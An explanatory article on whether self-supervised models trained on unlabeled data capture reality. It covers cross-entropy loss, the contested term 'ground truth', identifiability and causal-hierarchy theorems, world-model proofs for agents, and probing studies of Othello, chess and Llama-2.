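# Do models trained on unlabeled data reflect the ground truth of reality?

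## What is training on unlabeled data, and what would count as ground truth?

Most large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, get the bulk of their training from unlabeled data, meaning text, images, recordings or measurements that no person has labeled with the answer the model should learn. A program hides a piece of the data, the model predicts the hidden piece, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the error. Repeating this many billions of times produces systems that can write, translate and describe photographs. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way on enough data acquires an accurate picture of the world or can only acquire a picture of what people chose to write down, photograph and measure.

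### Learning by filling in blanks

Supervised learning, the older way of training, needs labels. To build a program that recognizes animals, a company might collect a few hundred thousand photographs and pay people to label each one "cat", "dog" or "horse". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the label the "answer" part of an example. The model takes in pixels and outputs a word, and training adjusts the model to make its words match the labels. This works well when there are enough labels, but Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra point out in *Self-supervised learning* (Meta AI, 2021) that nobody can label everything in the world, and that some tasks, such as translation for languages with few digital texts, lack enough labeled data.

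Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data. For example, a model receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and has to predict the next one, and its prediction is checked against the hidden word, "Canberra". Nobody has to annotate anything because, as course notes from Calvin University put it, "the next word is already there in the text". The same method works on images. If the square with the front legs is hidden in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the model has to compute the missing pixels from the ones around them.

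Many people still call this "unsupervised learning". The Meta AI essay calls that name misleading because the model gets far more feedback than it would from labels. For example, a page of text supplies several hundred answers to check predictions against, compared with one for a labeled photograph.

The training program checks the model's predictions by computing the loss, a number that is lower for better predictions. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss at that spot is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the probability was only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the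 millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

The average penalty, or loss, is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text, even if some of that text is wrong. Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in a training set, always after identical text, and that 90 writers continued with "Canberra" and ten with "Sydney", a common mistake. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is higher, at 0.47. In real training data, the preceding text usually differs between an atlas and a careless forum post, and a model can use that difference to predict which city comes next, but the target is still what the writer wrote.

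Those frequencies are an example of a data distribution, which is how often each possible item or sequence occurs in the source from which a developer draws the training set. Google's glossary includes the idea in its definition of machine learning, in which a trained model makes useful predictions on new data "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data. If the source changes, the predictions may not be useful. Textbook theory often assumes that the distribution stays the same and that each item is drawn independently of the others. The glossary calls this assumption "the ideal gas of machine learning", meaning that it is useful in the mathematics but almost never exactly true. For example, the distribution of visitors to a web page may be stable over an hour but change with the seasons over a year.

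A model can score every entry in a finite vocabulary, but it can't score every possible way to fill in a missing patch of an image. In 2021 the Meta AI essay gave this as the main reason self-supervised learning had done less for images than for text. One way around the problem is to train the model's representations directly instead of having it predict pixels. A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model uses internally to encode an input. For example, the training program feeds in two views of the same car, taken from slightly different spots at different times of day, and adjusts the model until the two lists of numbers are close together.

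A model could meet this goal by producing the same list for every picture. Researchers call this collapse, and much of their work goes into preventing it, for instance by also training the model to produce different lists for pictures of different things. Facebook used a related method to train a model called SEER on a billion unlabeled Instagram images. After further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, SEER's top prediction was the right category for 84.2 percent of test images. So even this prominent example of training on unlabeled data used labels at the end, to connect the representation to the names people use and to measure the result.

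If a model has a picture of the world, that picture would have to be in its representations. In the Meta AI essay, LeCun and Misra give the example of a sentence with two blanks, in which something chases something else in the savanna. They argue that to fill the blanks well, a system must learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope in the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens. No one gives the system these facts directly, so if it learns them, they must be encoded in the numbers that make up its representations.

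### From the ground to the dataset

"Ground truth" has two meanings, and a model trained on unlabeled data can reflect it in one sense but not the other.

The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the loose sense of "ground truth", "a fundamental truth", to a poem of 1833, according to the remote sensing scientist Iain Woodhouse in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (2021). The technical sense came later, from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse could not find its first use, but the evidence points to military reconnaissance. Documents in the CIA's archive use the term in January and February 1964, and a footnote in one of them explains it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another document describes the work involved: hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash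 photographs of the targets, and airport logs. The first civilian use in print followed in 1965, and in all these cases the term meant that somebody had observed the place in person.

Roger Hoffer wrote in a 1972 NASA report that the term "ground truth" had already fallen into disfavor, partly because mistakes in the field had sometimes made the data wrong. Woodhouse wants to retire the term altogether. He argues that field teams collect what measurement theory calls an "accepted reference value", a measurement that has errors of its own but that everyone has agreed to treat as correct. He grants that "ground truth" may have some validity in crop mapping, but thinks such exceptions are few.

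The term "ground truth" had long since spread from remote sensing to other fields. Woodhouse counted roughly 6,000 remote sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and some 22,000 in computer science and engineering. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil‑Fournier and Parikka, 2020) describes how its meaning changed. In machine learning, the term covers the output values that developers supply for training and testing a model, "obtained by any means". The paper compares a NASA quiz, in which players use their knowledge of geography to work out which part of the Earth a satellite image shows, with PlaNet, a 2016 Google project that trained a neural network to locate ordinary photographs. PlaNet learned from a huge set of pictures labeled with their locations, and its answers could be checked against stored locations without anyone visiting the places.

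Standard reference works now give contradictory definitions of ground truth. Google defines it as "Reality. The thing that actually happened", and gives the example of whether a student graduated within six years. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines it as the value of the target variable for an item of labeled data, and notes that this value need not match the real-world value. Either definition is workable, but a problem arises when someone measures agreement with a dataset and reports it as agreement with reality.

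*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes how investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74 percent accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92 percent. The investigators had changed the ground truth only in the sense of the reference dataset, since the surface of Mars was the same in both cases.

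Researchers are just as divided in how they use the term "ground truth". In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) surveyed recent papers and found that some authors still mean the best available outside measurement, while others mean whatever labels people or automated systems assigned. Sometimes labels are all that researchers can get. Researchers outside Twitter who study automated accounts, for example, cannot say with certainty how many accounts are automated, so they have nothing to check their labels against. Other authors have given up on a single correct label and treat disagreement among labelers as useful information. According to Offenhuber, many machine learning researchers would rather drop the term.

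Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, notes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that self-supervised learning uses reference answers only after training, to evaluate the finished product. He adds that most commercial systems combine self-supervised and supervised parts, so the pure case describes a stage of training better than it describes a chatbot. While the model is learning from raw text, ground truth is missing in both senses, because nobody has checked the sentences against the world or compiled a list of correct answers. If a travel blog gives Australia's capital as Sydney, training treats "Sydney" as the right answer for that sentence, even though the claim is false.

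### Three questions inside one

The hope that enough data could replace theory is older than today's models. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, argued in "The End of Theory" that with petabytes of data and enough computing power, scientists could stop framing hypotheses and let algorithms find the patterns. "Correlation supersedes causation," he wrote. He also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." Norvig says Anderson later told him he had been "going for a reaction", so the boldest version of the view may never have had a wholehearted defender. Norvig did agree with Anderson that very large amounts of data change how science works.

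LeCun and Misra make a more careful version of the claim in a Meta AI essay. They note that babies learn largely by watching, and pick up notions such as gravity and the permanence of objects long before anyone explains them. They call self-supervised learning one of the most promising ways to give machines similar background knowledge, and write that AI systems would be more useful if they could gain "a deeper, more nuanced understanding of reality" than the training data specify. They present this as a research program. One reply to such hopes is that data are never raw, as Jaton puts it in Issues in Science and Technology, because people decide what to collect and how to record it.

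The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "does the model reflect reality?" contains at least three questions. To separate them, suppose a tide gauge on a harbor pier records the height of the water every hour, and a developer trains a model on several years of its readings to predict the next one.

To check whether a model matches its data, the developer sets aside some readings before training and measures the model's loss on them afterwards. A low loss means the model has captured the data distribution. Training directly optimizes only the match between model and data.

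The data may not match the world. If the pier is sinking into the mud, the gauge shows the sea rising faster than it is, and a model that fits the readings perfectly reproduces the error. More readings from the same gauge will not reveal the error, though a surveyor with a second instrument could. With text and photographs, a mismatch can arise between the world and the record, meaning everything that people and instruments have written down, photographed or measured, or between the record and the training set, which is the part of the record that a developer has collected, filtered and given to a model.

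Whether the model captures how the world works depends on what its parameters encode. The moon and the sun drive the tides, and the model might encode the equivalent of their motions, or only a very good summary of past readings at this one pier. The two kinds of model would predict the same water levels in an ordinary week, but their predictions would differ during a rare alignment of moon and sun that the training years did not include.

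Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model trained on readings from the sinking pier could encode the lunar cycle correctly and still estimate the sea level several centimeters too high. If the readings were flawless and came from a stable pier, a model could learn to predict every ordinary tide without containing anything that corresponds to the moon.

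## What can correlations settle, even with unlimited data?

Real models train on limited data and never reach the lowest possible loss, so more text or a bigger network might fix any particular mistake they make. Theorists therefore also study an ideal learner, which has unlimited data from a single source, as many parameters as it needs and a training procedure that always finds the minimum loss. Its predictions match its data perfectly, but in the case of the sinking pier, it would still get the sea level wrong because the gauge readings are wrong. Several theorems describe what else such a learner cannot work out.

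### The lowest possible loss

Take one spot in a text. Let p(x) be how often the token x comes next there in the source, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. It does not contain q, so training cannot lower it. The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model. Since ln t never exceeds t − 1, the negative of the divergence is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the source. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, writes the loss for a whole document as a sum of such penalties, one per token,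 so the same reasoning applies after every opening the source can produce.

In the example of Australia's capital, most writers were right, but the optimal model also matches the frequencies when most writers are wrong. Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "Bats are", that 70 of them continue with "blind" and 30 with "sighted", and that nothing earlier in the documents helps to predict which. Bats can see, so the 70 documents are wrong. The optimal model gives "blind" a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives "sighted" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 4.61 nats on each of the 70 false documents and almost zero on the others, so its average loss is about 3.23 nats. The difference of 2.62 nats is the divergence. Adding a million more documents in the same proportions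 would not change any of these numbers.

Real documents usually contain clues, as with the atlas and the forum post, so an ideal learner may well produce the truth about bats when given the right opening. But nothing in the formula marks one continuation as true, and we need experiments with contradictory sources to learn how real models treat a disagreement.

### Text as a projection of the world

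The best-known argument that prediction teaches a model more than frequencies comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world". He argues that a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text in order to compress the text's statistical correlations really well, even though it may seem to learn only the correlations. On his account, the better the network predicts, the more faithful its representation is.

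Sutskever's example is a complicated detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. To do that reliably, it would have to follow the clues. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that learns to predict people could ever do better than people. Sutskever answered that predicting people well means working out what produces their behavior, including their thoughts and feelings, and that a model that had done so could guess what someone wiser than any real person would do. He called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding" in a talk that same spring (Stanford eCorner, 2023).

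Nobody disputes that text depends on the world, and how close training gets to the lowest loss depends largely on scale. The argument therefore rests mainly on the remaining premise, that a model cannot predict text well without representing the process that produced it.

This premise is worth taking seriously because no real model can store the frequency of every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 openings of only ten tokens, so a model has to find something shorter that generates the frequencies. Sutskever says that good compression must extract the "hidden secrets" in the data. He cites an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and developed a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive.

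However, real models are under pressure to compress because their size is limited. The ideal learner has no such limit and could reach the lowest loss with a gigantic table of frequencies. So the premise cannot follow from the loss alone. It is a claim about the inductive bias of real networks, meaning what they tend to assume when the data allow more than one conclusion. The claim may be right, but a compact description that predicts well can still be wrong. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries with circles upon circles around a stationary Earth, and researchers have since trained models on planetary orbits to see whether the models find a better description.

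A projection also loses information. A round shadow can come from a ball, a coin or a can held end-on, and more shadows from the same angle won't show which. And text depends on what its writers believe and invent. A perfect model of how the 100 documents about bats were produced would include both the eyesight of bats and the mistaken belief of 70 writers, and would still give "blind" a probability of 0.7. In the detective novel, there was no crime, and the culprit is whoever the author chose. Sutskever allows for this, since his claim is about what the model has learned and leaves open what it will say. He told Huang that a language model predicts how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that a truthful assistant requires additional training.

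### Hidden causes that fit equally well

The shadow problem has an exact counterpart in learning theory, the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. For example, suppose a learner knows which of nine harbors had a storm yesterday and has to guess about a tenth. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of storm and no storm over the ten harbors, two fit what the learner knows, one with a storm in the tenth harbor and one without. If all the patterns are equally likely, any rule for guessing will be right half of the time.

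The theorem depends on the equal weights, which don't describe the actual world. Neighboring harbors share their weather, so a learner that assumes neighbors are alike will do well, but it needs that assumption before it can infer anything about the tenth harbor from the other nine. Unlimited data reduce the problem by covering every case the source ever produces. For cases the source never produces, the learner's inductive bias still determines the prediction.

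Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a similar gap exists even for cases the learner has seen. They studied disentanglement, which means finding the separate hidden factors behind the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture. Their theorem assumes that the factors are statistically independent and that the learner sees only single, unlabeled items. Under those conditions, infinitely many other sets of factors, each a thorough mixture of the true ones, account for the data just as well.

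Suppose a program draws discs whose size and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some suitable scale. One learner describes each disc by its size and brightness. Another uses (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2. These mixtures are also independent of each other and follow the same bell curves, so both descriptions imply the same frequency for every possible picture. No number of discs can therefore support a person's judgment that only the first learner has found the real factors. That judgment has to come from an assumption or a different kind of data.

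Pairs of related items, such as the two views of the same car, are one different kind of data. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that contrastive learning, a form of training on such pairs, can recover the hidden factors, given several assumptions:

- Different hidden factors always produce different items.
- The factors are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere.
- Within a pair, the factors of one item scatter around those of the other in a specific bell-shaped pattern.
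- The representation has the right number of dimensions, and training reaches its optimum on unlimited data.

In the basic case, the model then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection, so it gets the distances between items right. But the two descriptions of the discs also differ only by a rotation combined with a reflection, so the model would still have no basis for treating size as a separate factor.

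Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) does not require the factors to have any particular distribution, and it credits Laiz and colleagues (2025) with a proof for systems that change over time. The 2026 theorem assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve both in the world and in the model, that the encoder (the part that turns an item into a representation) loses no information, and that the predictions range over the whole space of hidden variables. The model then recovers the true variables up to an affine transformation, meaning that its numbers may be a stretched, tilted and shifted version of them. The proof works because with any more complicated distortion of the variables, the errors would no longer follow a bell curve. But nobody observes the true variables, so someone who has only the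 data cannot check whether their errors follow a bell curve in the first place.

Pairs matter in practice too. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tried to match concepts across different models' representations. Making only the overall distributions agree did not recover which item in one model's representation corresponded to which item in another's. Supplying the correct partner for as little as 1 percent of the data was enough to fix this.

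Even perfect next-token predictions don't fully determine a language model's internal state. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for each token, and some changes to the list don't affect any score. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that an optimal predictor's list can still drift in these ways.

Sometimes the data do determine the hidden structure, and the only problem is how many examples a learner needs to find it. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) studies an artificial language in which every string is generated from a hidden tree with L levels, and each symbol can be written out in m different ways. To recover the tree, a learner that predicts tokens needs a number of examples that grows as m^(L+1), while one that predicts its own internal representations needs only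 about m^3. With m = 10 and L = 5, that is a million examples against a thousand, leaving aside constant factors. According to the paper, both kinds of learner should arrive at the same representations once data are plentiful, but it leaves testing this on real models to future work. More data would solve this problem, but would not help a learner choose between the two descriptions of the discs.

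### Seeing and doing

The most important questions that correlations leave open are about cause and effect. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts questions onto three rungs of what he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung is about seeing, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is low. The middle rung is about doing, such as how likely a storm is if someone pushes the barometer's needle down. The top rung is about what would have happened, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the needle had stayed high. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places both supervised and unsupervised learning on the lowest rung.

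Imagine that a weather station has recorded for many years whether there was a storm and whether the needle of its barometer was low. An ideal learner would end up with these probabilities:

| | Needle low | Needle not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No storm | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The table is enough to answer any question about how observed needle readings and storms are related. For example, when the needle is low, the chance of a storm is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. But suppose someone opens the case and forces the needle down. If storms move the needle, forcing it doesn't affect the weather, and the chance of a storm stays at 0.30. If the needle causes storms, the chance rises to about 0.79. Both possibilities fit all four probabilities in the table exactly, so we can't tell from the table which is right.

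With real barometers, a change in air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's drop, which also fits the table. Timing would help only partly. If the records showed that the needle always drops an hour before the storm, the storm could not have caused the drop, but air pressure could still cause both (0.30), or the needle could cause the storm (0.79). Thomas turns this kind of example into a short proof that no formula can work out the effect of an intervention from the observed frequencies alone, because it would have to return two different numbers for the same input. The proof also covers larger networks, because they too compute a function of their data. Thomas uses it to argue against the hypothesis that models converge on a single picture of reality, since what they share need not include causes if their data are purely observational.

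Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease, and nearly all of the resistant people also have high blood pressure. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug saves everyone who is resistant and kills everyone who is not. In the records, 74 percent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone were made to take it, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. The records are accurate, yet a learner that matched them perfectly would wrongly conclude that the drug raises survival overall if it treated the difference in survival rates as the drug's effect.

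The same authors prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows how general this is. They describe the world by a structural causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors and a rule for each observed variable that sets its value from those factors and other variables. They call this set of mechanisms the "ground truth", meaning the actual workings of the world, not a reference dataset. According to the theorem, for almost every such model, answers on one rung do not determine all the answers on the rung above. "Almost every" means that if someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.

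Correlations alone never fully determine what interventions would do, because for any causal model there is another with exactly the same observed frequencies in which interventions have different results. If some of the variables depend on each other, a single hidden factor can set all of them in the other model, so that forcing one to change has no effect on the rest. If none of them do, the other model can contain an influence that doesn't appear in the observed frequencies. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, half of all patients recover, and the two are unrelated in the records. The treatment may do nothing. But Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model with the same records in which giving the treatment to everyone would raise recovery from one half to three quarters. In that model, the patients whom the treatment would help never take it.

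The theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, as the paper notes in a footnote. Researchers can often infer more by adding assumptions. One common assumption is faithfulness, which rules out causal influences that cancel each other exactly and so leave no trace in the data. Under this assumption, observations of several variables can reveal parts of the causal diagram. The theorem shows only that extra information is needed and that more observations of the same kind cannot supply it.

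### Reading about experiments

A language model's training text may already contain some of that information, because scientists, mechanics, cooks and programmers intervene in the world and write down what happened. Someone who reads "I pushed the needle down and the weather stayed fine" learns about the effect of an intervention without touching a barometer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point central to their reply to Pearl in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They argue that the results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who only reads about them.

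One study tested whether a learner could pick up a strategy for finding causes from records of an expert's experiments. Each episode had five variables, connected by a new set of causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used what it had found to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, the learner only predicted the expert's moves and never acted itself. By design, variable D never influenced variable E in the training episodes. At test time, the learner could run its own experiments in systems where D was the main influence on E. It still came close to the best possible score, and its choices fitted the expert's strategy better than they fitted simpler rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for sets of five that it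 had never met in training.

In some cases, explanations helped even more than demonstrations. The researchers trained other learners on scenes in which the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the correlations in the data could not show which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict sentences explaining the reward by shape later chose by shape when the features no longer occurred together, and learners given explanations based on another feature chose by that feature.

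The team then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as color or shape. When a third feature mattered instead, such as texture, Chinchilla could still find the right answer by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The team had picked those examples because they worked well on the first two features, so the result is evidence that a text-trained model can do this with a good prompt, but weaker evidence about what it does without one.

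None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem rules out answering questions about interventions from observational data alone, and these learners had data from interventions or could collect some. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and simple, that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners, and that learning by acting can be much more effective. A language model can also learn from an experiment only if someone ran it and described it, and the training loss does not distinguish careful experiments from botched or invented ones. Still, the reply refutes the simplest version of the objection, that a system trained only to predict text must be ignorant of causes because it never acts.

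### What good performance would prove

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that a system that keeps making good decisions when conditions change must have learned an approximately correct causal model of whatever produces its data.

The proof treats the system's decisions as measurements. Suppose a skipper wants to stay in port if the chance of a storm is above 50 percent and to sail otherwise. Someone tells him that the needle is low because a mechanic has jammed it there. If storms move the needle, the chance of a storm is still 0.30 and he should sail, but if the needle causes storms, the chance is 0.79 and he should stay. If he reliably chooses well after such news, an observer can tell from his choice which way the causation runs. Now suppose a weather machine also produces a storm with probability r, and the skipper knows r. His best choice switches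 from sailing to staying when r + (1 − r) × 0.30 reaches 0.50, at about r = 0.29. An observer who sees him switch at that point can calculate the 0.30 from it.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. An observer who knows the best decisions under a large enough set of interventions can reconstruct all the causal relations among the variables that affect the outcome, including variables that the agent never sees. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decisions do not change the environment. The second assumption holds for prediction but not for most kinds of action. The proof also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which a variable happens to make no difference to the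 average outcome.

The theorem applies only to agents that make consistently good decisions under many kinds of intervention, so it does not show that capable language models have causal models of the world. It also implies that if training data leave a causal relation undetermined, no agent that learns only from those data can be guaranteed to cope with all the changes for which the relation matters. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, which is consistent with the weather table. The theorem does provide a test for causal knowledge. Consistently good decisions under many kinds of intervention would be evidence of it, however the agent was trained, but good performance under familiar conditions would not.

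Later papers extended the result. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan showed in 2025 that it also holds for sequences of decisions in which the agent does affect its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals instead of new conditions. In an environment with a fixed set of states, an agent chooses between two goals, for example getting a certain result from an action at most 30 times in 100 tries, or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the number at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the result's probability. If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent, the paper's formula limits the error to about 0.10 for goals with 50 steps and about 0.03 for goals with 500.

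They prove that an observer can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its task without any model of how its environment responds. They also tried the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and that see only part of their environment, although the model an observer can extract is less accurate when the agent randomizes.

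The world model in these later proofs contains only the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. Richens and colleagues point out that this usually doesn't determine how two simultaneous events affect each other. If the storm and the low needle always arrived together, an agent could reach every goal as reliably as possible without learning which caused the other.

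## Do models trained only to predict discover the structure behind their data?

The theorems about agents apply to systems that make good decisions under many conditions, but most models only learn to predict. Researchers study what a real network learns from prediction by training it on data from a small world whose rules they know, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. They give the network only the moves or the positions, then look for the rules inside it.

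### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A transcript of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to work through all the flips to know a disc's current color.

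In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and it had no information about which squares were neighbors. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 percent when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

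To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The researchers recorded the activations and the true board after each move, trained probes on 80 percent of these pairs and tested them on the rest. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which can compute more, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network.

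A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the network may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc. When the model continued from there, its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the model's predictions in such tests with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

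Nanda and colleagues also found out why the linear probes had failed. The first team had trained them to classify each disc as black or white. Othello-GPT instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe trained on that distinction classified 99.6 percent of the squares correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some structure, since the network may encode it differently from how the researchers expected.

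High probe scores can mislead too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that researchers should compare every probe score with a floor, the score they could get from simple features of the input. In Othello, a program that records who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80 percent of the squares right. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74 percent, so it gave no evidence that the model had computed the flips. The probe based on whose turn it is scored 99 percent against a floor of 81, and simple features can't explain that gap.

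Later studies extended the finding to more models and games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model without probes and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several games with different rules. Where the games overlapped, the models used a shared representation of the board and a separate mechanism for determining which rules applied.

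Even so, the internal board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move on, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut might be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's late moves, which suggests it uses both the board and shortcuts.

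Chess models do worse when an opponent tries to make them fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess transcripts and had an adversary play white against them. The adversary made only legal moves, but chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every model eventually made one. For example, one model was trained to predict the next token in ten million random games. It made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when white played the moves the model considered most probable, 67 percent when white played random moves, and 97 percent when white was the adversary.

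Another adversary tried to make the board that a probe read from the model as wrong as possible. This attack succeeded against the same model in only 54 percent of games, less often than random play. It should have been effective if the model used that board to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in the predictions. So a network trained on moves can learn to represent and use the board, as Othello-GPT does, but low error on ordinary games doesn't show that it has learned the rules.

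### The map behind the names

Language models train on text about the real world, and some facts about that world are easy to look up. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map from Llama-2, a family of language models made by Meta. They fed in the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to output latitude and longitude. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures, training probes to output the year each person died.

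Each probe's score is its R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On names not used to train the probes, the largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this may not mean the model contains a map. The model might encode only which country a place is in. Because the probe is trained on the coordinates of many French places, it could learn to output "central France" for anything French, and the geography would then be in the probe rather than the model. To check, they trained new probes, each with one country left out. The error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the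 right direction but at the wrong spot. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test without a language model. He used static word vectors, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. He could predict a place's coordinates from the average vector of the words in its name, with an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59. Names of eastern places, for example, have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places are closer to words associated with American universities. Garg predicted coordinates by counting short strings of letters in the names, with an R-squared of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York, where many names contain a borough or a number. The score of 0.36 is therefore no evidence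 that Llama-2 contains a map of the city.

The language model still did better than the word vectors. The smallest Llama-2 scored 0.88 in Barenholtz's version of the test, but always guessing the average position of a place's country would score 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When he left out a whole continent at a time, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position.

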